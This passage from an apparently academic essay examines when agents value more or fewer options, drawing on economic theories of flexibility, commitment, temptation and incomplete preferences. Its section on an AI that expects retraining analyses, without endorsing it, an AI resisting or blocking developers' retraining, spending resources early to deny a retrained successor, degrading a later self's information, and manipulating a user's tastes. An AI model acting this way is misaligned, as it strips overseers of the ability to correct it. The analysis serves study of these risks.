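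The size of the option value depends on the case, and the OECD chapter found few estimates. In 2002, Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty about the value of tropical forests in Costa Rica justified some extra conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a 2008 survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, Corrigan and colleagues estimated how much people would need to be paid to accept the improvement now instead of waiting a year to learn more about its value. This amount was more than 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvement in total, though the survey had only 158 respondents.

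### Diminishing returns

Suppose an agent can collect any number of options before she learns what each is worth. She knows only that each one is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The best of n options is worth less than t only if all of them are, which has probability tⁿ. Integrating the probability that the best exceeds t, 1 − tⁿ, from 0 to 1 gives an expected value of n/(n + 1). One option is worth 1/2 on average, the better of two is worth 2/3, and the best of ten is worth 10/11.

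The nth option therefore adds 1/(n(n + 1)). If each option costs 0.02, the agent buys the sixth, which adds about 0.024, but not the seventh, which adds about 0.018. If the price were 100 times lower, she would stop at 70, less than twelve times as many. So she isn't trying to accumulate as many options as possible, even though she knows nothing about each one's value beyond its range.

This stopping point depends on option values being capped at 1. If an option may be worth far more than average, an agent has reason to look for longer. The table compares three cases in which each option is worth 0.5 on average and costs 0.02.

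| How the value of each option is distributed | What the nth option adds | Where the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 | 1/(n(n + 1)) | 6 |
| Exponential: no ceiling, but large values are very rare | 1/(2n) | 25 |
| Pareto: doubling a high value makes it only four times less likely to be exceeded | about 0.22/√n | 122 |

In each case the gain from one more option eventually falls below any fixed price, as it does whenever a single option has a finite expected value. But although the three agents expect the same value from each option and are all unsure what it will be worth, one buys about twenty times as many as another. To predict how hard an uncertain agent will work for more options, we would need to know how good it thinks the best cases might be.

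The options also have to be independent. Ten restaurants that serve the same steak are worth no more to the diner than one, because if she wants chicken, none of them will suit her.

### Why counting options goes wrong

The number of options is a poor guide to their value when some are better than others. Suppose a second restaurant serves chicken and fish, and fish is worth 0.2 to the diner on a steak evening and 0.5 on a chicken evening. She would order the fish on a steak evening, which has probability 0.9, and the chicken on a chicken evening, when it is worth 1. This restaurant is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28. The steak restaurant has half as many dishes but is worth 0.9.

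This is consistent with a preference for flexibility, because steak isn't on the second menu. An agent that lost steak and gained two other dishes would have more options and be much worse off.

Some economists have nevertheless given reasons for counting. They wanted to measure how much freedom of choice a menu offers, which may differ from how much good the chooser expects to get from it. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms:

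1. All menus with a single item offer the same freedom, since none of them gives any choice.
2. A menu with two items offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
3. Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Together, these axioms imply that menus are ranked by their number of items. Any two one-item menus tie, so if we add the same item to both, the two-item menus also tie. Two-item menus with no items in common tie because we can get from one to the other by replacing one item at a time. The same reasoning works for menus of three or more items, and the second axiom puts longer menus ahead of shorter ones. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the rule naive.

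The diner violates all three axioms. She prefers steak alone to chicken alone. A menu with two steak dishes she likes equally is no better for her than a menu with only one of them. She also prefers steak pie alone to chicken alone, but adding sirloin to both menus reverses her preference, because pie and sirloin are worth 0.9 together and chicken and sirloin are worth 1. The two steak dishes also raise the question of what should count as one option, which comes up again with duplicate states in models of AI.

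Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, surveys how preferences can enter such rankings. In the case he calls "plural preferences", the agent has several possible preferences and doesn't know which will be hers when she chooses. Her values are uncertain in the sense used here; she doesn't hold several at once. Under one cautious rule, a menu offers at least as much freedom as another only if, under every possible preference, its best item is at least as good as the other's. This rule cannot rank the steak restaurant against the one with chicken and fish, because the diner prefers a different one in each mood.

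Foster describes how Arrow, in 1995, made the ranking of menus complete by giving each possible preference a probability and averaging the utility of the best item, as the diner did. If every ranking of the options is possible and equally likely, Arrow's measure can reduce to Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule. Similarly, the expected best of the uniform options above depended only on n. So counting can rank menus correctly for an agent that has no reason to expect any option to suit it better than another. Even then, a menu's value isn't proportional to the number of options, since five uniform options are worth 0.83 and ten are worth 0.91.

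Arrow and Amartya Sen gave different reasons for caring about freedom of choice. In Arrow's approach, a longer menu helps because we don't know what we will want. In *Freedom and Social Choice* (2006), he still mildly supported this "flexibility" interpretation, while pointing out difficulties in existing attempts to measure freedom.

Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, asked whether freedom might be valuable in itself as well as for what it helps us achieve. He observed that in standard economics, a consumer who loses every affordable option except her favorite is as well off as before. Sen thought we should at least question this. He also separated the extent of someone's freedom from its importance to her well-being, so a person could lose a good deal of freedom even if she would have chosen the same thing anyway. Foster gives the example of Jill, a graduate whose favorite career is civil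 engineering. We may think it matters whether she chooses it from many occupations or it is the only one open to her.

We can tell these reasons apart once the agent becomes sure of her taste. If she values options as Arrow suggests, she stops caring about the ones she won't use, but if she values choice for its own sake, she still cares about them. An agent of the second kind would seek options even if she were certain of everything, because having them is one of her goals.

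A planner could also reward flexibility directly. *Decision Flexibility*, by Chávez and Shachter, defines two ways to measure it. The first counts an act as brittle if it falls far short, on average, of the best act for each outcome. The paper proves that the least brittle act is the one with the highest expected utility, so an agent that maximizes expected utility already has this kind of flexibility. The second measures how well an act would hold up if new information changed the agent's probabilities, treating every possible revision as equally likely. The most flexible act by this measure may not have the highest expected utility, and an agent that chose it would be setting aside its own view of which revisions are likely.

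### What follows from uncertainty alone

Even an agent that is sure of its taste has no reason to refuse a free option, so uncertainty isn't needed to explain why an agent accepts one. Whether an uncertain agent will make a sacrifice for an option depends on the size of the sacrifice and on every quantity in the formula. If the diner has only a 30 percent chance of learning her mood before she orders, the option of chicken is worth 0.03 to her, and she shouldn't drive far for it. An agent that already has good options for each of its likely tastes will also give up little for another, however unsure it is about which taste it will have. So uncertainty alone gives no reason to expect an AI system to make large sacrifices for more options. We would also have to show that it expects to learn its values later, that the new options might be much better than those it has, and that it can't learn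 its values with less sacrifice before it commits itself.

When an agent gains options at other people's expense, its decision also depends on how much weight it gives their losses. Suppose the diner can get chicken on her menu only by holding a second table, which leaves another party worse off by 0.3. If she counts their loss at a fraction w of her own, she takes the table when the option's value to her, 0.1, is greater than 0.3w, or when w is less than a third. If she were completely unsure of her mood, the second table would be worth 0.5 to her, more than the other party's loss, so she would take it even if she cared about them as much as herself. If she gave their loss no weight, she would take the table even when she was 99 percent sure that she wanted steak.

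## When would an agent rather have fewer options?

Kreps assumed that a longer menu is never worse, but he remarked that agents who foresee a change in their tastes may want to bind themselves. Strotz had already presented a theory of such agents in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). Its epigraph comes from the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus tells his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go.

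### Binding a later self

Strotz imagines a consumer who has a fixed amount to spend over his life and who may care less about a pleasure the further off it is. The weight he gives each date changes as it comes closer, so a plan that was best last year may not be best now, even if nothing has surprised him. Strotz proved that the consumer will always keep to his plans only if the weight changes by the same proportion with each further period of delay. In that case, 1957 matters as much relative to 1958 when he looks ahead from 1956 as it does when 1957 arrives.

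In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy describe an agent that breaks this rule. It divides the value of a payment t days away by 1 + t. It knows on Monday that it will choose on Tuesday between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday the 16 is worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 is worth 30/3 = 10, so it hopes to wait for the 30. On Tuesday the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 is worth 30/2 = 15, so it takes the 16.

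If the agent foresees this on Monday, a menu with both payments is worth 8 to it and a menu with only the 30 is worth 10. It therefore has a preference for commitment, meaning it ranks some menu below one of that menu's subsets. It would give up anything worth less than 2 to remove the Tuesday payment from the menu.

Strotz calls this strategy precommitment. His examples include savings clubs that pay poor interest and his own decision to spread his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on the money. A consumer who can't bind himself can still choose the best plan he will actually carry out. Later work, including Hammond's *Changing tastes and coherent dynamic choice* (1976), distinguishes sophisticated agents, who foresee what they will do, from naive ones, who don't. Only a sophisticated agent has a reason to shorten its menu, because a naive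 one expects to wait until Wednesday and thinks both menus are worth 10.

Strotz thought the puzzle was why people don't bind themselves more often. He answered that people are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, so they are willing to pay for more choice later. He saw, more than twenty years before Kreps's theorem, that the same person can have reasons both to shorten a menu and to lengthen it.

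### Whose taste counts?

The steak-and-chicken diner can have either reason, depending on how she regards her later taste. In Kreps's version, she is glad to satisfy whichever taste she turns out to have. Now suppose that on Monday she wants to eat steak on Friday, whatever her mood then. She still predicts a 0.1 probability that she will order chicken if it is on the menu, but she considers that a mistake.

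| Menu | She counts only her later taste | She counts only her present taste |
|---|---|---|
| Steak only | 0.9 | 1 |
| Chicken only | 0.1 | 0 |
| Steak and chicken | 1 | 0.9 |

In both columns, she is predicted to order chicken one evening in ten at a restaurant that serves both dishes. But adding chicken to the steak menu gains her 0.1 in one column and loses her 0.1 in the other.

She might also take both tastes into account. Let L be the weight she gives on Monday to her later taste, and 1 − L the weight she gives to her present one. Adding chicken changes nothing on a steak evening. On a chicken evening it gives the later taste 1 and takes 1 from the present taste, so on average it is worth

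0.1 × (L − (1 − L)) = 0.1(2L − 1).

L measures how much she endorses her later taste. At L = 1 she is Kreps's diner, and at L = 0 she is like Strotz's agent. At L = 1/2 she doesn't care whether the restaurant has chicken, even though she is just as unsure about Friday as before.

The break-even point can be lower than one half. If eating chicken would be only 0.25 worse by her present taste, because she thinks chicken is nearly as good, then adding it is worth 0.1 × (L − 0.25(1 − L)), which is positive when L is more than 0.2. An agent may therefore keep options open for a taste it endorses only slightly, provided that acting on that taste does little harm by its present standards.

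An observer couldn't tell from a diner's orders whether she would pay to have chicken on the menu or to keep it off, but her restaurant bookings would show it. For the same reason, we can't conclude that a system wants options just because we can't predict what it will do with them.

### Options that hurt even if nobody takes them

In Strotz's theory, a tempting option does harm because the later self takes it. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, also allowed for options that can do harm even when the agent resists them. In the morning, their agent wants a vegetarian lunch but knows she will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. If both are on the menu, she may still order the vegetarian dish, but the effort of resisting the hamburger makes her worse off than if it weren't there.

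Gul and Pesendorfer replaced Kreps's monotonicity with set betweenness. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the two menus combined are no better than A and no worse than B. This allows a diner who wants to eat vegetarian but is tempted by hamburgers to rank the vegetarian restaurant first, a restaurant with both dishes second, and the hamburger restaurant last.

Suppose the agent's ranking of menus of lotteries satisfies set betweenness, along with completeness, transitivity, continuity and the independence condition of expected-utility theory. Gul and Pesendorfer proved that there are then two utility functions, u and v, such that she ranks menus by

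U(A) = the largest u(x) + v(x) among the items x in A, minus the largest v(y) among the items y in A.

Here u ranks the items when she can commit to one, and v measures how tempting each is. She chooses the item with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the difference in v between the most tempting item and the one she chooses.

For example, suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 4. On a menu with both, u + v is 10 for the vegetarian dish and 8 for the hamburger, so she orders the vegetarian dish. That menu is worth 10 − 4 = 6 to her, compared with 10 for the vegetarian restaurant and 4 for the hamburger restaurant. She would give up as much as 4 units of utility to have the hamburger removed, even though she wouldn't order it.

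If her craving were stronger, with v = 7 for the hamburger, its u + v would be 11 and she would order it. The menu would be worth 11 − 7 = 4, the same as the hamburger alone. In general, adding one tempting item to a menu with one better item lowers the menu's value by the effort of resisting or the harm of giving in, whichever is smaller.

Gul and Pesendorfer stress that their agent's preferences don't change between morning and lunchtime. In Strotz's model, removing an option benefits one self at the expense of another, so nobody can say that the person as a whole is better off. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent has only one set of preferences, and by those she is better off without the hamburger.

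### Wanting more options and fewer at once

Uncertainty and temptation can affect the same agent. The formula that Dekel and colleagues studied in 2001 allowed an agent to want flexibility in some contingencies and commitment in others. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, write a version of it with a finite list of tastes:

V(A) is the sum, over the positive states, of the value of the best item in A in each state, minus the same sum over the negative states.

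A positive state is a taste that the agent is glad to satisfy, as in Kreps's formula. A negative state is a taste that makes a menu worse the better the menu satisfies it. An agent whose ranking of menus fits a formula built from these states never minds a longer menu if and only if some version of the formula that fits her ranking has no negative states. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula has one positive state, u + v, and one negative state, v.

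Suppose the steak-and-chicken diner finds a fried platter hard to resist. Her positive states still give her 0.9 for steak and 0.1 for chicken, and a negative state assigns 0.3 to the platter and 0 to the other dishes. Steak alone is worth 0.9, steak and chicken together are worth 1, and a menu with all three is worth 0.7. She would give up as much as 0.1 to have chicken on the menu and as much as 0.3 to keep the platter off it, so whether she wants more options depends on which ones they are.

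An agent may want a dish on one menu but not on another. Dekel and colleagues describe a dieter whose considered judgement ranks broccoli first, low-fat frozen yogurt second and ice cream last. She thinks she is as likely to be tempted as not. If she is tempted, ice cream tempts her most and yogurt almost as much. With the numbers they give her, the menus score as follows.

| Menu | Score | Score with yogurt added |
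|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 6 | 5 |
| Broccoli and ice cream | 3 | 4 |

(The paper prints 5 for the menu with all three foods, but its formula gives 4. The menus rank the same either way.) Adding yogurt makes the broccoli restaurant worse because it might tempt her, but where there is already ice cream, yogurt gives her a less harmful way to give in.

This dieter never values flexibility for its own sake. Dekel and colleagues state this as the condition that every menu contains some item she would be at least as happy to commit to in advance as to have the whole menu. For the dieter, that item is broccoli whenever it is available. Kreps's diner doesn't meet this condition, because neither dish alone is as good for her as a menu with both. We can use the condition to ask whether an agent wants options because it is uncertain about what is good. If it can already name an option it would be content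 to be stuck with, it gains nothing from a longer menu.

The 2009 paper leaves out doubt about what is best in order to isolate temptation, and says that allowing it would make the agent's tastes much harder to identify. Stovall (2013), in *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences*, models an agent who expects temptation and is also unsure what is best for her. He extends Gul and Pesendorfer's model to three periods, and the agent chooses a set of menus in the first.

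### An AI that expects retraining

An AI system may expect its developers to retrain it, which could change its goals. Omohundro and Bostrom both argued that a sufficiently capable agent would usually try to prevent this. An agent chooses the actions that best serve its current goal, but its later actions will serve whatever goal it has then. If its goal changes, its later actions will probably do less for the current one, so the change is a loss judged by its current goal. Omohundro allowed some exceptions, such as an agent vulnerable to blackmail, which might gain by visibly giving itself a dislike of giving in. More recently, Gallow proved that rational choice is biased towards preserving one's desires in a model where those desires are drawn at random.

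This argument gives the AI a reason to remove later options as well as to resist retraining. Suppose an AI has 100 units of computing time. If it uses them all now, it has to rush and achieves 80 units of its goal. If it waits, it can achieve 100, but with probability r its developers will have retrained it by then, and the retrained system will use all the computing time for something else. Waiting is therefore worth 100(1 − r) on average. If r is more than 0.2, the AI should use all its computing time now, leaving none for the retrained system, even though its goal is fixed and it knows that resources are useful.

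Blocking the retraining would be better still for this AI. If r is 0.5, waiting is worth 50, spending now is worth 80, and blocking the retraining and then waiting is worth 100. The AI would give up as much as 20 to block the retraining, or as much as 50 if it couldn't use its resources early. So an AI that can easily commit its resources in advance has less reason to resist retraining. Blocking is also more serious than spending early, because it takes an option away from the developers, whereas spending early only takes one from the AI's successor (assuming the AI was entitled to use the computing time).

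Miller and Yampolskiy describe more drastic ways an AGI might bind a later self it doesn't trust. It might reduce that self's intelligence and resources, or corrupt the information it receives, so that the later self knows what its predecessor wanted and finds it safer to comply than to decide for itself. This is the opposite of the cognitive enhancement and resource gathering on Bostrom's list, although it comes from the same wish to achieve a present goal. They add that the method fails if the later self will face too many different situations for its predecessor to give instructions for each. Dekel and colleagues describe a similar problem for people, in which someone who locks money away to stop himself from overspending may then find it harder to pay for the home repairs he is also tempted to put off.

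An AGI that could rewrite itself would have a neater solution. The agent with the two payments could divide the value of money by 1 + t + m, where m is the number of days since it made the change. If it did this on Monday, then on Tuesday it would still value the 16 at 16/2 = 8 and the 30 at 30/3 = 10, so it would wait without needing to remove the smaller payment. Miller and Yampolskiy also list reasons why an AGI might not do this, such as safeguards that its creators had installed or a wish to hide its abilities from them. Their argument is about a hypothetical system, and the paper reports no experiments.

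### Can an agent approve of its later values?

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an agent can't prefer its future preferences to its present ones, because those future preferences would then already be its present ones. The argument holds for the agent with the two payments, which on Monday disagrees with its Tuesday self about the same two sums of money. It doesn't rule out the case of Kreps's diner, whose utility function over pairs of a dish and a mood stays the same while her moods vary.

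The goal-preservation argument still applies to her wish for a dinner that suits her mood. She has no reason to prevent a change of mood, but she does have a reason to refuse a drug that would make her stop caring whether her dinner suits her mood, because she would then stop pursuing what she cares about on Monday.

An agent that endorsed every later taste would face a new problem, because it could satisfy its later self by changing that self's tastes instead of adding options to the menu. For example, a diner who counted any future satisfaction as equally good could train herself to love the cheapest dish in town and book a restaurant that served nothing else.

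Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem for a human user whose changing tastes an AI can influence. In one example, an AI can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. An AI that adds up his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead. An AI that uses only his initial ratings would leave him alone, but if he had been a believer from the start, it would keep him a believer and ignore any later change of mind.

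Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either rewards influence that people might not want or is too cautious to be practical. One of them lets the AI act only in ways that all the person's possible selves consider at least as good as the AI doing nothing, and in Bob's case this rules out every action. When they change the story about Bob but keep the mathematics the same, the same influence can seem desirable. So L depends on what the change is and how it came about, and can't be derived from the probabilities and utilities alone.

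This suggests a serious objection to giving each agent a single L. Most of us welcome a change of taste that comes from learning something and reject one that comes from manipulation, as in Bostrom's distinction between changing our values and changing our beliefs about them. Suppose the diner's 0.1 chance of ordering chicken has two sources. There is a 0.06 chance that she discovers she likes chicken better, which she endorses completely, and a 0.04 chance that an advertisement on the restaurant wall changes her taste, which she doesn't endorse at all. Adding chicken to the steak menu is then worth 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02. It would be worth 0.06 in a restaurant without the advertisement. An agent like this has less to gain from a longer menu than from control over what influences its taste.

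An AI could likewise regard retraining as a correction of its mistakes or as tampering. If it sees a correction, it has a reason to leave its successor well supplied. In the computing-time example, with r at 0.5 and the same weights as for the diner, waiting is worth 50 + 50L and spending now is worth 80 − 40L, so waiting is better when L is more than a third. But the AI would use its present values to classify the change, so an AI already sure of its goals might see nothing to correct and count all retraining as tampering.

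It may also be hard to tell from outside which changes an agent has accepted. Strotz observed that parents and society teach many people to plan consistently. These lessons change some people's tastes, but others only learn to act as if their tastes had changed, and they return to their old preferences in occasional splurges or when they get a chance to bind themselves. A retrained AI might similarly have new goals or only new habits, and an observer might have to wait for an unusual opportunity to find out which.

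### Which uncertain agents want options?

The flexibility argument therefore applies only to an agent that expects to learn its taste in time and sufficiently endorses the tastes that would lead it to use the extra option. An agent that is only uncertain about what it will do may want the option removed. An agent that expects some changes in its tastes that it endorses and others that it rejects has to weigh the two against each other for each option.

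Suppose the AI with the computing time is now unsure which of two goals is right, thinks they are equally likely, and expects to find out if it waits. If it spends everything now, it must pick one goal and has a one-half chance of being right, so spending now is worth 40 instead of 80. Waiting is still worth 100(1 − r), where r is the chance that someone will first retrain it to a third goal that it rejects. So it should spend now only if r is above 0.6, compared with 0.2 if it were sure of its goal.

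In this example, uncertainty about values makes the AI keep its resources when a more certain AI would use them up. But expecting to be retrained gives it a reason to use them before then. That reason is strongest for money, computing power and other resources that serve almost any goal, because a successor with the wrong goal could use them too. The AI could safely leave behind a tool that served only the first two goals, since the retrained system would have no use for it.

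## Does the argument work for several values held at once?

The AI with 100 units of computing time kept them because it was unsure which of two goals was right and expected to find out. Suppose instead that it were sure of both goals and wanted to achieve both. However long it waited, it would still have to decide how to divide the time between them. The woman who has a job offer abroad and a father at home has the same difficulty.

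To see what a longer menu is worth to an agent with several values, suppose a diner cares about both her enjoyment and her health, and scores three dishes on each.

| Dish | Enjoyment | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Steak | 1 | 0 |
| Chicken | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed plate | 0.6 | 0.6 |

She knows these scores on Monday, and they will be the same on Friday. But she has no obvious way to combine the two scores into one.

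### Four rules for the same dishes

She might treat her two values as two possible tastes, each equally likely to be the one that counts on Friday. She then rates a menu as Kreps's diner does, by taking the best dish for each value and averaging the two scores. Or she might give the values fixed equal weights, average each dish's two scores, and rate a menu by its highest average. If she is cautious, she might judge each dish by the worse of its two scores and rate a menu by the highest of these.

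| Menu | Equal odds | Equal weights | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mixed plate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Steak and chicken | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Finally, she might refuse to trade one value against the other and rank menus only when both values agree. Under this unanimity rule, menu A is at least as good as menu B if, for every dish on B, some dish on A does at least as well on both enjoyment and health. None of her three dishes beats another on both, so she can rank two menus only if one contains the other. The three dishes make seven menus and 21 pairs of menus, and she can't rank nine of those pairs, including steak and chicken against the mixed plate.

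With equal odds, she would give up as much as 0.5 to have chicken added to a steak menu. With equal weights, or if she goes by the worst score, she would give up nothing for it. She would still give something up to add the mixed plate to the steak menu, but only because she wants that dish. A restaurant that served only the mixed plate would suit her as well as one that served all three dishes.

### Picking before or after combining the values

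The rules disagree mainly because the diner picks dishes and combines scores in a different order under each. With equal odds, she picks a dish for each value separately, steak for enjoyment and chicken for health, and then combines the results. With equal weights, she combines each dish's two scores and then picks. The order matters whether she averages the scores or takes the worse one, as the value of the menu with steak and chicken shows.

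| How she combines the scores | Picks a dish for each value, then combines | Combines each dish's scores, then picks |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0.5 |
| Worse of the two | 1 | 0 |

The mixed plate alone is worth 0.6 in all four cases. Picking the best dish for each value and then combining never gives a lower figure than combining first, because each value's best dish is at least as good for that value as any single dish she might choose. Good's theorem about free information rests on the same inequality.

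Picking the best dish for each taste before combining the scores is right for a diner who will have one taste on Friday and will know which. She will eat the steak or the chicken, whichever that taste favors, and the dish's other score won't matter. A diner with two lasting values also eats one dish, but both of its scores count. No dish scores 1 for both enjoyment and health, so a rule that credits the menu with both overstates its value to her.

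She may still have a different reason to want both dishes. Suppose she eats at the same restaurant every week and judges a year of dinners by the worse of its two average scores. Steak every week gives her 0 by this measure, while alternating steak and chicken gives her 0.5 on each value, so the second dish is worth a lot to her. But she wants both dishes because she will eat both, and she would lose nothing by ordering the whole year's dinners in January. She therefore has no reason to pay for the freedom to decide each night.

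An AI system with several goals might want a variety of resources if different resources serve different goals. It would want them as means to its ends, an ordinary reason that applies equally to an agent whose plans are completely fixed.

### Will the conflict be settled by Friday?

These calculations assume that the conflict lasts. Sen (1997) distinguished two ways someone may fail to rank a pair of options. Her ranking is tentatively incomplete if she hasn't ranked the pair yet but might do so with more thought or information, and assertively incomplete if she holds that the pair can't be ranked. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020), in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, argue that the two call for different attitudes to menus. A person who expects to rank the options before the final choice has a reason to keep both, but one who doesn't expect to gains nothing by postponing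 the choice.

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), the philosopher Kangyu Wang gives a famous example of the second kind. A student of Jean-Paul Sartre's had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. Wang argues that the choice would still have been hard even if the student could have predicted exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer.

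The two options were not tied either. If they had been, any small improvement to one would have broken the tie. Our diner can run the same test by asking whether a slightly better steak would make her prefer steak to chicken. If it wouldn't, she wasn't indifferent between them, and philosophers call such options incommensurable.

Wang acknowledges that some philosophers disagree and think hard choices are hard only because we don't know enough. On their view, there is a correct exchange rate between enjoyment and health, and the diner hasn't found it. Having plural values would then be a kind of uncertainty about values. This would revive the flexibility argument in principle, but for it to apply, the diner would have to discover the correct rate before she orders, and people have long argued about such rates.

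The diner might also form a preference without discovering anything. Wang holds that people often resolve hard choices by deliberating until they prefer one option, though their information hasn't changed. It makes no difference to the value of a menu whether she discovers a rate of exchange or decides on one, so long as on Monday she endorses the rate she will have on Friday.

Suppose she expects to settle on a weight w for enjoyment and 1 − w for health, and thinks every w between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Steak is then worth w on Friday, chicken is worth 1 − w, and the mixed plate is worth 0.6 whatever w is. On average, steak alone is worth 0.5, the mixed plate 0.6, steak and chicken together 0.75, and all three dishes 0.76. If she is instead sure that w will lie between 0.4 and 0.6, with every value in that range equally likely, steak and chicken together are worth only 0.55. The mixed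 plate is still worth 0.6, and adding the other dishes gains her nothing.

So the longer menu is valuable to the extent that she expects to resolve the conflict between her values, and might resolve it in ways that call for different dishes. The conflict alone doesn't make the menu valuable. An agent that expects to settle on a balanced compromise can choose that compromise now.

### What theories of incomplete preferences assume

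Economists have studied this problem by starting with a preference that leaves some pairs of options unranked and asking how menus should be ranked given that preference. Their answers differ because they assume different things about the later choice from the menu.

Arlegi and Nieto (2001), in *Incomplete preferences and the preference for flexibility*, start from a vague preference over single options that may be incomplete and even intransitive. Under their consistency condition, adding an option improves a menu exactly when nothing already on it is strictly better than the new option. Chicken therefore improves a steak menu, and the mixed plate improves a menu of steak and chicken. A smaller steak that scored 0.8 for enjoyment and 0 for health would add nothing. Arlegi and colleagues group this theory with those in which the agent is unsure now but expects to know her preference when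 she makes the final choice.

*Indecisiveness, preference for flexibility, and a unique subjective state space* (Koida, 2018) extends the condition to menus of lotteries. An option now adds value exactly when the agent can't match or beat it by choosing from the menu or randomizing among its items. Given some standard conditions, Koida proves that one set of utility functions explains both why the agent can't rank some options and why she prefers longer menus. She can't rank two options if the utilities disagree about them, and she values flexibility because any of the utilities may turn out to be hers.

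Koida's result connects indecision directly to a taste for options, as the argument about AI requires, but its condition already assumes that connection. The diner who judges dishes by their worst score is a counterexample to the connection. She breaks the condition because her two values disagree about steak and chicken, yet she is no better off with both dishes on the menu than with steak alone. Koida's own example is a shopper who hesitates between sunscreen and an umbrella because she doesn't know what the weather will be, and who will find the choice easy once she does. The states in the theory are subjective, so the weather stands for something that perhaps only the shopper notices. The diner's case has nothing that corresponds to the weather.

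Koida also mentions that we can read the agent as a group of people. Her indecision is then a disagreement among them, and a longer menu improves their joint welfare. The equal-odds calculation applies if one member will be drawn at random to order for everyone, but not if they all have to share the dish.

Kraus and Sagi (1999), in *Inter-temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, describe the later choice in more detail. Their agent has a complete ranking each time she chooses, but in advance she knows only that it will respect a partial ranking. The partial ranking places one lottery above another when every utility function in some set agrees. Kraus and Sagi add a time-consistency condition, which makes the value of a menu depend on the options that nothing else on the menu beats under every utility in the set. It follows that she strictly prefers an enlarged menu to the original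 if and only if the additions include an option that nothing on the original menu beats under every utility in the set. They also show that the set of tastes she might have can only shrink or stay the same over time.

The diner's set might shrink from every possible weight on enjoyment on Monday to a narrow range by Friday. If she can foresee the range, she can book the right dish now. If it might be close to 0 or close to 1, she wants both steak and chicken available. Because the theory allows the set to stay the same, it doesn't guarantee that an agent with two values will ever be down to one ranking of them, except in the sense that she has to choose somehow. Kraus and Sagi caution that disagreement within the set doesn't by itself imply that future tastes are unknown. For example, an agent who always goes by the worst expected utility in the set also fits their partial ranking, and she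 may know her final ranking from the start.

Kraus and Sagi's discussion of "extreme tastes" is also relevant to the mixed plate. They imagine someone who might be in the mood for a Shakespeare play or a comic opera, but never for something in between. She has no use for a mixture of the two, but their time-consistency condition, as first stated, requires her to value it. Similarly, the equal-odds diner gains nothing when a restaurant with steak and chicken adds the mixed plate. Kraus and Sagi show how to weaken the condition to allow for such people.

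Pejsachowicz and Toussaert (2017), in *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility*, study an agent who follows the rule "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open." Her underlying ranking of menus is incomplete, and the rule fills the gaps to produce the complete ranking that an observer sees. They find that, under the usual conditions of independence and continuity, any indecision forces her to prefer flexibility everywhere. For example, if she is unsure about steak and chicken, she cannot also want to keep fries off her menu.

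This result is striking, but the preference for options comes from the rule, which makes sense only if the agent's doubt may be resolved before she has to choose. Arlegi and colleagues trace the result to that assumption. Someone who knows she will be just as torn on Friday has no reason to adopt the rule, and she can be indecisive about some things and disciplined about others.

*Indecisiveness aversion and preference for commitment* (Danan, Guerdjikova and Zimper, 2012) makes the opposite assumption about the later choice, that the agent expects to still be unsure when she orders. She dislikes having to choose between options she can't rank, and fears that her choice will turn out to be the worst of them. She ignores options that are worse than another whatever her true preference is, and she prefers menus with fewer of the rest. Suppose each of the diner's two values has a probability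 of one half of turning out to be the one that mattered, but she finds out only after dinner and always expects to have ordered the wrong dish. A menu with only steak is worth 0.5 to her, and a menu with steak and chicken is worth 0. She would give up as much as 0.5 to have chicken taken off the menu, the same amount the equal-odds diner would give up to have it added.

Arlegi and colleagues allow both kinds of gap in one theory. A second option improves a menu if the agent can't yet rank it against the first but expects to be able to later, and makes the menu worse if she expects never to. Their extreme case comes from the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a prisoner at Auschwitz has to decide which of her two children will live, and would presumably rather not have had to. The woman with the job offer may also feel some relief if the company withdraws it. The dieter has a different reason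 for wanting a shorter menu, and would still rather have the longer menu than fries alone, whereas a person who hates an impossible choice would rather have either option alone than both.

The paper distinguishes two versions of this aversion. In one, any unranked pair on the menu is unpleasant. In the other, a pair matters only if the agent might choose from it, so a vegetarian who can't rank chicken against turkey doesn't mind a menu that offers both alongside a vegetarian meal. The discomfort is a psychological assumption in both versions, and a later paper by the same authors, *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences* (2022), tests it on people. An AI system would share it only if something about its design made an unranked pair a disadvantage to it.

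A planner who chooses menus for other people has to weigh both effects. *Flexibility of choice versus reduction of ambiguity* formalizes this trade-off and concludes that the best menu is a maximal set of options in which people can compare every pair. That excludes any menu containing two of our diner's three dishes.

### A small fee

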